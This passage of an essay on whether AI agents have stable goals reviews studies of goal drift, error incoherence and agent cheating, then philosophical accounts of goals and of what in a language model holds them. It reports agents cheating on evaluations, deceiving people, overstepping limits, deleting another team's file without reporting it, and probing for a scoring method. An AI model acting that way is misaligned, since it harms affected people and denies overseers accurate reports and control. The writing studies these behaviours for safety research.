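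In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters and then rewrote their prompts to call for low emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Omohundro predicted that agents would protect their goals, and an agent that did so would also have kept pursuing profit. But Qwen3's behavior fits a habit of continuing the existing record much better than an attachment to profit. It had given up profit when it inherited a record of green investments, so in both experiments it bought what the record showed, whichever goal the prompt contained.

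Crossing the record with the instruction is a good test because each explanation predicts different purchases. An agent with a lasting goal would ignore both, one with a temporary goal would follow the instruction, as GPT-5.1 did, and one with a habit of continuing patterns would follow the record. The strength of that habit depends on the setting, though. When Menon and colleagues had the models order patients in a simulated emergency room, most recovered from an inherited record much more easily, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than rebalancing a portfolio.

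The trading experiments could also have missed a lasting goal. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in prompts, and say that goals acquired in training need separate study. The greater drift away from profit might reflect a standing preference for green investment, or the emails about the environment may have been more persuasive. Giving the models a budget and no goal would help show which explanation is right.

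### Are the failures consistent?

If an agent had a lasting goal that conflicted with its instructions, one might expect its failures to follow a consistent pattern. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in a blog post that fears about misaligned AI assume a superintelligent system would be "supercoherent", always pursuing one goal. He wrote that people, though apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are a "hot mess" of conflicting behaviour and changing objectives. He and Hägele's team later tried to measure how messy AI systems are.

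They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of the total. Suppose an agent writes a program that either passes an automatic test or fails it, and passes with probability *p*. The error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p):

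| How often the agent fails the test | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| One time in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all older models by late 2026, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The more steps a model took, the more of its error came from variance between attempts. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models were about as inconsistent as the smaller ones or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving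 towards it consistently.

In a blog summary, Hägele and colleagues wrote that incoherence "rather than systematic misalignment" increasingly dominates failures as tasks get harder. RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that we can learn very little about a model's goals from the share of its error due to variance. By this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent, while a rock is perfectly coherent. Likewise, the most reliable agent in the table has the highest incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model with such tiny errors would be much better to have, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems. That is a fair defence of measuring errors, but it doesn't make incoherence a measure of goals.

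*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments fit more than one conclusion. Questions that take more reasoning are usually harder, so difficulty could explain why incoherence rises with the length of reasoning. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long ones were about as accurate but much less consistent. But an attempt may be long because the model's reasoning has gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, so extra reasoning doesn't seem to cause incoherence by itself.

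Erratic mistakes on an exam are compatible with any of the three explanations of conduct, just as a chess player who blunders at random still wants to win. These experiments also gave the models little reason to make consistent errors, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where the score closely matched what people wanted. They expect such errors to become more important where the match is poor. A more revealing test would run the same agent many times on a task with a tempting wrong outcome, such as full marks for unfinished work, and check whether its failures cluster around that outcome.

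### Cheating

Tests of cheating come close to testing whether agents pursue stable goals. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules forbid. It did not prompt any of the models it tested to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a news report on the results, gives rates of attempted cheating in cybersecurity tests in July that range from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats such figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases.

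The company Gray Swan published a wider comparison in December 2026. One of the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting it. The table also includes figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

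| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models here cheat least, which suggests that being good at tasks does not inevitably make a system chase its score by any available means. Cheating rates for three models from one company range from 8% to nearly 63%. AISI likewise thinks that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is. A rate may be low partly because a model treats the task as a possible test, which Menon and colleagues noticed some of their trading agents doing, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

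In the most serious case, the Hugging Face break-in, the OpenAI agents seemed to be looking for the scoring method rather than the answers, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A lasting goal of scoring well would explain that, but so would the goal of passing this particular test. In a progress report from June, before the break-in, METR (2026) had found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This slightly favours temporary goals, because an agent whose goal outlasted its task would have more use for such power.

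Deleting the file is also consistent with a temporary goal, since it did free up space and the instruction didn't cover the other team's work. But training may simply have rewarded shortcuts until they became a habit. Such a habit might spread to other behavior. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

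Changing the tests would help to separate these explanations, because they predict different responses:

| Change to the test | If the agent has a lasting goal of high scores | If its goal is to finish this task | If it has a habit of taking shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convince the agent that nobody will score its work | It loses its reason to cheat | It stops faking results but still takes shortcuts that do the job | It keeps taking familiar shortcuts, even useless ones |
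| Offer full marks for leaving the task undone | It accepts | It refuses | It accepts only if the offer resembles something from training |
| Provide a shortcut unlike any in training | It looks for the shortcut and uses it | It uses the shortcut if that finishes the task | It usually misses the shortcut |

An average rate of cheating doesn't show whether a model cheats only in certain tasks or across all of them. A model could average 4% by cheating on every attempt at one of the 25 tasks and never in the others, which would suggest a habit triggered by something in that task. It could also average 4% by cheating once in every 25 attempts at each task, which would make a habit tied to one kind of task much less likely.

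## Are goals in the system or in the observer's description?

Suppose further tests showed that a model cheats at about the same rate in all 25 tasks, and only when cheating would raise its score. Some researchers would conclude that it has a goal of scoring well. Others would say that such a goal describes its behaviour well, but that they still had to check whether the model contains that goal. The two groups might agree about every test result but disagree about what it means to have a goal.

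*Interpretivism* is the view that a system has a goal if and only if attributing that goal to it predicts and explains its behavior well. A *structural account* also requires particular states or mechanisms inside the system, or a particular history that produced them.

### The intentional stance

The best-known interpretivist is Dennett, whose intentional stance is the basis for several measures of goal-directedness, including the one by MacDermott and colleagues. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compares three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we predict its behavior from its materials and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume it will do what its designer meant it to do. This lets almost anyone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the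 thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has seen, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

According to Dennett, a system has a goal if that goal belongs to the interpretation that best predicts the system's behavior. The intentional stance, which predicts behavior by attributing beliefs and goals, works for people nearly all the time. It also works for chess programs and, to a small extent, for thermostats.

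An interpretivist can decline to attribute goals to a system when doing so doesn't help predict its behaviour. Without this restriction, even a lectern would seem to have goals, since it behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett points out that we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up its wants to fit, so attributing them doesn't help us predict anything new. An interpretivist can reject the goal "do whatever the robot was going to do anyway" for the same reason.

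Xu and Rivera summarise the intentional stance as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett wanted to discourage that reading. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

He illustrates this with Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle. A woman answers her telephone, asks whether the caller is really bringing the boss to dinner, and tells them to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating an enormous number of details, such as the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. If the Martians didn't see people as having goals, the human's success would look like magic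 to them. They would have missed a real regularity, because the car would have arrived by some route whatever the traffic did.

### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this more precise with pictures made of dots. Each has ten rows of 90 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, and some of the dots are wrong. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions usually takes fewer bits. If nine dots are wrong, giving the position of each takes about ten bits, so the list takes about 90 bits and the rule adds only a little. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even the most efficient code needs about 730 bits. If half are wrong, the rule saves no bits and there is no pattern left. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody ever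 finds that description.

The warehouse robot can start from 17 squares, and a choice of four directions takes two bits, so a list of its moves takes 34 bits. If the observer already has a map and a method for finding shortest routes, it takes just over four bits to say which of the 18 squares the robot is heading for, and one more to settle the only square from which two routes are equally short. Describing the robot as going to the parcel therefore shortens the description from 34 bits to just over five. But an observer without a route-finding method would have to include one in the description, and in such a small maze this would probably add more bits than it saved. The philosopher Manolo Martínez and a co-author derive a test for real patterns from *conditional* complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given other information.

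Predicting a system's behaviour from its goals can save far more effort than it does in a small maze. In the Game of Life, every cell of a grid is either on or off, and one short rule determines its next state from its eight neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that some patterns of cells work as general-purpose computers, so a large enough pattern could play chess against itself. You could predict its next move by tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move in your head. Dennett holds that this difference in effort makes it true that the pattern is trying to achieve checkmate.

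Suppose Jones and Brown both bet on what somebody will do next, using different accounts of what she wants. Each account is sometimes wrong, in different cases, and each bettor treats his own account's failures as noise. Dennett accepts the uncomfortable consequence that, if both get rich, there may be no deeper fact about which account gives her real goals. The same could be true of an AI agent if "it wants a high score" and "it wants to please the user" predicted its behaviour equally well but failed on different tasks.

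### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame of reference we choose, much as a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground. They argue that each part of a common four-part definition of agency depends on such a choice.

- *An agent has a boundary.* When a neural network learns to act, we can count all its layers and its random-number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers. The best policy can change with the choice. Similarly, we can draw the boundary round a thermostat's sensor or round the sensor and the boiler.
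- *An agent is the source of its actions.* A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks a wall over. To tell such cases apart, we need a model of what causes what, and the causal test for agents can give different answers when researchers choose different variables.
- *An agent has a goal.* A broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. To exclude goals like this, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or useful explanations.
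- *An agent adapts.* A policy that gives a different output for each input is adaptive if any change of output counts. But the rule linking inputs to outputs never changes, so the same policy isn't adaptive if only a change of rule counts.

Abel and colleagues argue informally and leave a proof and the exact definition of a frame to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, since one frame is clearly more convenient than the others for most purposes. They suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict and explain, which would bring their view close to Dennett's.

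Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, uses a physical example to show how much the appearance of a goal depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. A gas fills two chambers with a small door between them. A demon opens the door only for molecules moving from right to left, and eventually all the gas is on the left. If we define the system as the gas alone, it reaches the same final state from nearly any starting point, as though it wanted to shrink. If we include the demon and its memory, different starting points lead to different final states, because the memory still records where every molecule began. But Samengo doesn't think all descriptions are equally good, since "the gas wants to shrink" would lead to bad predictions if the demon worked only some of the time.

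A description can depend on an observer's choices and still be right or wrong. An interpretivist can therefore accept much of Rajcic and Søgaard's case that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, and still hold that some goal attributions are mistaken.

### Goals as inner states

Dennett's main opponent in *Real Patterns* is the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, like sentences in an inner language. On Fodor's view, the pattern we notice in someone's behaviour is an imperfect copy of a more precise pattern inside their head.

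Dennett explains the difference with two programs that make his striped pictures. One prints perfect stripes and then adds random errors. The other starts with vague smudges of dots and sharpens them by repeatedly picking a small window and turning all its dots the majority colour. The finished pictures look much alike, but only the first program contained the perfect stripes. Similarly, a network might store a goal and sometimes make mistakes in pursuing it. Or it might contain thousands of small habits that together look like the pursuit of a goal, although no part of the network represents one.

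A *representational* theory of goals counts only the first network as having a goal. It requires an internal state that stands for the outcome and guides what the system does. The warehouse planner meets both conditions, because its stored line stands for reaching the parcel's square and all its moves depend on that line.

Psychologists test for something similar in animals. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters make the food unpleasant, away from the lever, and later let the rat press the lever again without giving it any food. If the rat represents the food and what the food is worth, it should press less from the first minute. If it has only learned that pressing is good, it should keep pressing until it learns otherwise. Psychologists call the first kind of control *goal-directed* and the second *habitual*.

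This use of "goal-directed" is stricter than most measures of goal-directedness require. A rat that acts out of habit but reliably gets its food would still score well on many of them.

### Goals from a learning history

Other structural accounts look at how a state came to have its role. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an output is an action only if three conditions hold:

1. Some internal state of the system goes along with a feature of its surroundings.
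2. The system learns to produce that output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly *because* the state goes along with that feature.

For example, a bird's visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in front of the bird. The bird tries some, finds them tasty, and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. The state now represents red pellets, because its connection with red pellets is the reason it came to cause pecking. A thermostat has a state that tracks the temperature and turns on the heating, but Dretske's conditions exclude it because someone built it that way. They also exclude plants whose flowers change colour with the season.

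Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks these conditions are still too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures by *supervised learning*, in which training compares each output with the correct one. Some pattern of its activity correlates with pictures of pandas, and training linked that pattern to the label "panda" because of this correlation. AlexNet therefore passes Dretske's test, but it is odd to say that it pursues a goal.

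Butlin's solution is to require a learning process that is sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. Reinforcement learning usually has this feature. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

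R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, γ is a discount for delay, and Q(s′, a′) is the system's estimate of the value of the best action in its new state.

Suppose a robot can turn left and earn 1 point at once, or turn right, earn nothing, and enter a room where its next action earns 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction removes the whole error. The first time the robot turns right, its estimate for that turn stays at 0, but the estimate for the action in the room rises to 10. The second time, the error for the turn is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9. This raises the estimate for turning right to 9, compared with 1 for turning left, so the robot will turn right because of what it can do afterwards.

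AlexNet can't learn anything like this because its labels have no effect on which picture it sees next, and training scores each label separately. Butlin therefore counts reinforcement learners as agents with goals and supervised learners as non-agents, though he also excludes systems that learn from reward but whose choices never change their later options.

Butlin explains why history matters so much by comparing learning with natural selection. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is a heart's function, and a heart that doesn't pump has failed at something. In the same way, reinforcement learning preserves whatever led to more reward over a whole series of actions. This gives the system as a whole a standard by which it can succeed or fail, and Butlin calls that kind of standard a goal. A system can have a goal in this sense without the goal-directed control that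 psychologists test for in rats.

Butlin's account has some surprising results. The warehouse planner has no goal, because it never learned anything. A network frozen after reinforcement learning is still an agent, although the causal test for agents would generally exclude it. A second network trained by supervised learning to copy the first one's every move isn't an agent, even if the two always behave alike, because its training never took account of the results of its moves. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of a living person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first.

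By the same reasoning, Butlin argued in 2022 that language models trained only to predict text are not agents, because their outputs during training do not affect what they see next. Models since trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools seem to meet his condition for agency.

Dennett objected to Dretske that it isn't clear why learning has to set up the connection, when evolution or design could also do so. The objection is strong in the planner's case. A theory of goals that excludes the robot with "stand on B" written into its program may still explain which goals are a system's own and which belong to its designer, but that is a narrower question than whether the system has a goal.

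### Five scales instead of one line

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids choosing a single requirement by treating agency as a profile with five dimensions.

| Dimension | What raises a system's score | The warehouse planner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking out certain states in many situations; at a higher level, representing outcomes and their value | High |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; relying on what it has learned | Low, since it learns nothing |
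| Efficacy | Changing the world without a person's help | High inside the warehouse |
| Planning | Having *learned* to choose actions for what they make possible later | None, since a programmer supplied the method |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons | None |

Dung adopts Dennett's view for the lowest level of goal-directedness, and agrees that the patterns are objective. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful chemicals. A pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state it keeps seeking out. Dung requires representations for the higher level, as structural accounts do. Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for any agency, but the other four dimensions of agency can vary independently.

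In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that a system can act for reasons if it searches ahead with a model of its environment. Dung replies that this ability amounts only to goal-directed control. Acting for reasons in the traditional sense may also require a system to consider its reasons and approve or reject them.

A profile like this is more informative than a yes or no, and it removes some, but not all, of the disputes that are only about the word "agent". One of the five scales still includes a judgement about history, so a planner can plan and still get no score for planning. It is also unclear which of the two levels of goal-directedness a prediction about an AI system should rely on.

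### A lookup table that fits on a phone

The planner and the lookup table behave identically in the original maze. If that maze is the only evidence, an interpretivist has no grounds for attributing the goal to one and not the other. But Dennett asks for a system whose behaviour is reliably predictable over a wide range of cases, and the 17-entry table fails if someone leaves a crate in the corridor. Someone who holds a structural account reaches the same conclusion by examining the program.

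The harder case is a table that can't be detected from its behavior. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses one to argue that intelligence depends on how a system processes information, and that two systems could match in everything they do *and would do* while only one of them was intelligent. In the example, a huge team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, and a machine stores them all. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each reply, it looks for a conversation that matches everything so far. The machine could keep up any conversation for an hour, but the only intelligence involved would be the programmers'.

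One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If there were just 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, a 20-turn conversation could go in 10⁶⁰ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But Block's argument is about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be possible in principle. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects to the argument itself, on the grounds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

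In the warehouse example, an interpretivist can't dismiss the lookup table as too big to build. The table covers every 25-square maze with five billion entries, and at two bits an entry it takes up roughly 1.3 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. A robot using it would get round any crate and follow the parcel anywhere on the grid. An interpretivist should probably accept that this robot has the goal of reaching the parcel, within warehouses of that size. On a representational theory it doesn't, because each entry gives only a direction. Anyone who finds the interpretivist's answer absurd can compare the two robots in a warehouse of 36 squares, where the planner needs only a new map but the table has no entries. The two robots do therefore behave differently, but an observer has to know to test them in a larger warehouse to see it.

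The verdicts on all the variations are:

| What drives the robot | Interpretivism | Representational theory | Butlin's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner | Goal | Goal | No goal |
| The table with 17 entries | Goal only in the original maze | No goal | No goal |
| The table with five billion entries | Goal on any 25-square grid | No goal | No goal |
| A network trained by reward | Goal, as far as the behaviour extends | Depends on its inner states | Goal |
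| A network trained to copy that one | The same as the network it copies | Depends on its inner states | No goal |

Dennett also thinks the two sides will usually agree about complicated systems. A simple thermostat would work just as well if someone connected it to a water tank, so there is little reason to say its states are about temperature. Suppose we give it eyes to notice people shivering, and let it choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition needs more internal machinery and leaves fewer other jobs that machinery could do, until only one interpretation fits. Designers who try to produce such behaviour by listing cases soon face impossibly long lists, so a capable system must have some compact way of representing things. Dennett expects some version of the inner-language hypothesis to prove correct, but warns that this is an empirical guess.

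### A goal that does nothing

Structural accounts have the opposite problem. Suppose an engineer installs the 17-entry table in the planner, disconnects the search routine and forgets to delete the line "stand on B". If someone changes the line to "stand on A", the robot still drives to the parcel. An inspector who found the line would mistake it for the robot's goal.

Researchers have found less clear-cut cases of this in trained networks. In some language models, for example, activity at a line break can be used to predict the coming rhyme but has almost no influence on it.

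A representational theory can exclude the leftover line because the line no longer guides anything. Dennett would agree, since he says that only its role in regulating behaviour could make an internal feature a representation. A purely historical theory has more trouble excluding the line. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, and a state that training built to steer a robot might keep that function after someone disconnects it. Butlin can answer that the state counts only if it still causes the outputs, but then the present mechanism matters as well as the past.

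It is also hard to tell whether a state has stopped guiding behaviour or guides it only in some situations. Suppose the engineer left the search routine connected as a backup for when the robot gets stuck. In ordinary use, changing the stored line would have no effect, so the line would seem obsolete. But if a crate blocked the corridor, the routine would run and the line would guide the robot. To say that a state guides behaviour, we have to specify in which situations, and structural accounts were meant to avoid that sort of choice.

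### Knowing where to look

Richard Ngo, who argued with Yudkowsky about whether capable systems need goals, objects on practical grounds that the intentional stance predicts well only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. We do know this for people. Dennett's instructions are to begin with the desires a person ought to have, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and to add stranger ones only when there is a special story behind them. For a chess program, we can get candidate goals from the rules of chess. Nobody has a similar list for a neural network with a trillion weights. We wanted a theory of goals so that we could find out whether our ideas about human goals extend to such a system.

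Ngo also points out that a system can try to reach a goal without doing what would best achieve it. He thinks that to identify such a system's goals, we have to examine how it reasons.

Interpretivists reply that a pattern can exist without anyone knowing how to look for it. Dennett imagines a chess player made of cells in the Game of Life. Someone who had no idea that cells could play chess would see no meaning in them, but someone who guessed that they were playing chess could easily predict what they would do. The pattern would have existed before the guess, just as a message in cipher exists before anyone guesses the key.

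This is a good answer to the charge that interpretivism makes goals subjective, but it doesn't answer Ngo. A researcher deciding whether to release a model needs to know its goals beforehand, and the existence of a right interpretation doesn't help if nobody can identify it. The CoinRun agent's behavior fitted "get the coin" and "go to the right" equally well throughout training. An interpretivist could say that the second was the better description only after somebody had moved the coin.

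Looking inside the system doesn't necessarily settle the question either. Ngo admits that the idea of an "explicitly represented" goal is vague, since it isn't clear what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. He suggests assessing several abilities separately, including whether a system makes long plans, chooses them for their results and changes them when circumstances change.

### Interventions and unfamiliar situations

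*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, places thermostat-like systems, living things and language models on one continuum. It proposes using interventions to test whether a system only appears to have goals or has mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". These distinctions are meant to show when it is justified to describe a system as an agent, and who should be responsible for what it does. The paper ends with a research programme for measuring, locating and controlling goals in AI systems.

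In the warehouse, we could test whether a goal is *stored* by changing the stored destination and seeing whether the robot drives somewhere else. We could test whether it is *stabilised* by slightly corrupting the stored destination and seeing whether anything in the system restores it. The planner would pass the first test and fail the second, because it drives to whatever destination is stored. The giant table would fail both, since it has no stored destination to change. A system that passed both would be much closer to having a fixed goal than either of these robots.

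An interpretivist can accept these results as further facts about how the system behaves when someone interferes with it. But the two sides would expect different results from an experiment on a system nobody understands yet. A single edit should redirect a capable network in many different tasks if the network stores its goal in one place, but should change only one or two habits if its apparent goal is the joint effect of many. On Fodor's view, knowing the inner goal should also let us predict some of the "noise" in a system's behaviour. On Dennett's view, two interpretations might always fit the behaviour equally well, with nothing inside the system to settle which is right.

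The difference matters most when a system meets something new. Someone who has only watched the planner and the 17-entry table in the original maze will expect both to handle a crate the same way, while someone who has read both programs will not. Xu and Rivera note that people commonly expect goal-directed systems to adapt well to unfamiliar settings. On a structural account, we would expect such adaptation only where the stored outcome, the model of the world and the connection between them all still work.

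Historical accounts are less useful for predicting what a system will do. A frozen network and its perfect copy will act the same way in every situation, even if only one of them has a goal in Butlin's sense. A real copy would be imperfect, and might well behave differently in situations its training data left out. But we can't tell from a history of reinforcement learning which goal a system will pursue in those situations. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin even though it had the kind of history Butlin requires.

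Finding a plan inside a network isn't enough to predict what the system will do, because other parts of the network may override the plan, as sometimes happens in the chess program Leela. To predict behavior in an unfamiliar case from a network's internals, researchers have to trace the whole path from the stored outcome to the final choice. So far, they have come close to this only in small networks with narrow tasks. Predictions about how large language models will behave in new situations still depend mostly on their past behavior.

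## If a language model has goals, what exactly has them?

To predict a language model's behaviour from its past behaviour, we have to decide what counts as the same thing acting again. One model may be working for thousands of people at once, in conversations that share no memory. A lie in one conversation may be evidence about all the others or only about that one.

Philosophers call this the *individuation problem*. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe it as the problem of identifying which processes in language models belong to the same mind. Even people who think minds in language models are only a useful fiction face it, because they still have to say what the fiction is about.

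### One bug and two conversations

Suppose a shop's website charges sales tax twice on some orders, and a programmer tells a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent is a language model in a scaffold that lets it read files, run tests and keep notes. It starts a second conversation with a copy of itself and tells the copy only to list every place where the program calculates tax. The copy has the same weights but never sees the programmer's request. It sends back a list of 14 places, and its conversation ends. The agent corrects the order page, writes a note that refunds have the same fault, and stops. The next morning, the scaffold starts a new conversation with the note in the prompt, and the agent repairs the refunds.

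At least four things could be what has the goal:

| What has the goal | What the goal is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | Something general, such as doing what the prompt asks, since the same weights are doing other jobs for other people | Until developers retrain or retire the model |
| A character the model produces, such as the helpful assistant | Being helpful, which today means fixing a bug | As long as the model keeps producing that character |
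| A single conversation | Correcting the order page in one, listing tax calculations in the other | Until that conversation ends, which takes the copy a few minutes |
| The model together with its scaffold | Removing the double tax everywhere, including refunds | Until someone deletes the task and the notes, even if the model changes overnight |

The choice affects what we should expect if the programmer cancels the job while the copy is still searching. If the goal belongs to the whole system, everything should stop. If each conversation has its own goal, the copy will keep searching until the scaffold tells it to stop, because nothing in its text has changed.

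*The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) reports that Douglas and colleagues distinguish six, adding a collective and a lineage to the four above. In the example, the collective might be the agent and its copy together, and the lineage would include next year's version of the model. Douglas and colleagues tested whether models can adopt these boundaries, but as Loi points out, the fact that a model can adopt a boundary doesn't show that it is the right one.

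### Weights, hardware and memory

The weights are the easiest candidate to identify, but the philosopher David Chalmers rejects them for three reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise. A set of weights is an abstract mathematical function, which need not exist anywhere as a running system. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the coding agent learns where the tax calculations are. And the same weights produce such different behaviour in different conversations that no coherent set of desires fits them all. A very general goal, like doing what the prompt asks, could fit every conversation, but it predicts almost nothing about the website until we add the prompt.

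The hardware is a worse candidate, because one processor may serve many conversations at once, and successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California. Much of the literature therefore favours something like a *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware it uses.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even a conversation is too loosely connected to contain a lasting mind. The model computes each token in a separate pass through the network, and Birch argues that only the transcript and the weights link one pass to the next. He calls the apparent speaker a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also reuses the results of its earlier computations. When Llama 3 70B has read 100 tokens and is working on the next, it has 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each of which can carry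 a list of 128 numbers. A planned rhyme such as "rabbit" can influence the rest of a line through these links. If a different model took over halfway through the line, it would receive the words already written but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count the new model as a different mind.

Birch still has a point, because when a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually recomputes all these results from the transcript and gets nearly identical ones. The transcript and the weights are therefore enough to rebuild the rest. But it hardly matters for predicting the agent's behavior whether a plan has persisted or the server has rebuilt it.

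### A character in many conversations

A model can also change character during a conversation, and its preferences may change too. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Gilg and colleagues that found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model favours a task. When the model acted as the usual assistant, activations along this direction were high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When it took on an "evil" persona, they were high for the phishing email. The preference seems to have belonged to the persona rather than to the model as a whole.

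Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being. They left the text unchanged but shifted the stored activations for the model's earlier replies towards the assistant persona. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time before the edit and a "language model" every time after it. The result, which they treat as preliminary, suggests that the character a model plays depends partly on its own earlier activations, not only on the text.

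If characters have goals, the coding agent and its copy might be a single helpful assistant in two places. Beckmann and Butlin take this possibility seriously, provided that the character corresponds to a distinct and stable region of the model's activations. The evidence for such regions is still limited. The view also implies that one mind can hold contradictory beliefs. For instance, the copy might find a tax calculation in a file that the agent believes contains none. Beckmann and Butlin don't think this rules out the view, since people believe different things at different times, and a branching mind could do the same across its branches.

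Loi's account suggests a simpler reading, in which "the assistant wants to be helpful" may describe a way of behaving that many conversations share, without identifying one thing that wants to help in all of them. This would make helpfulness similar to a musical style. Experienced listeners can recognise a new guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour, and another guitarist can imitate his style. The style is real, but it isn't an individual that persists from solo to solo.

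### Representing a board and wanting to win

So far, the candidates are only places where a goal could be. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models meet the conditions that philosophers have set for beliefs and desires. They start with internal representation and collect five conditions from competing theories:

1. The system's internal states carry information about the world.
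2. Those states affect what the system does.
3. The system reasons with them in ways that would make sense in ordinary human thinking.
4. Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
5. They came to carry this information through some process of selection.

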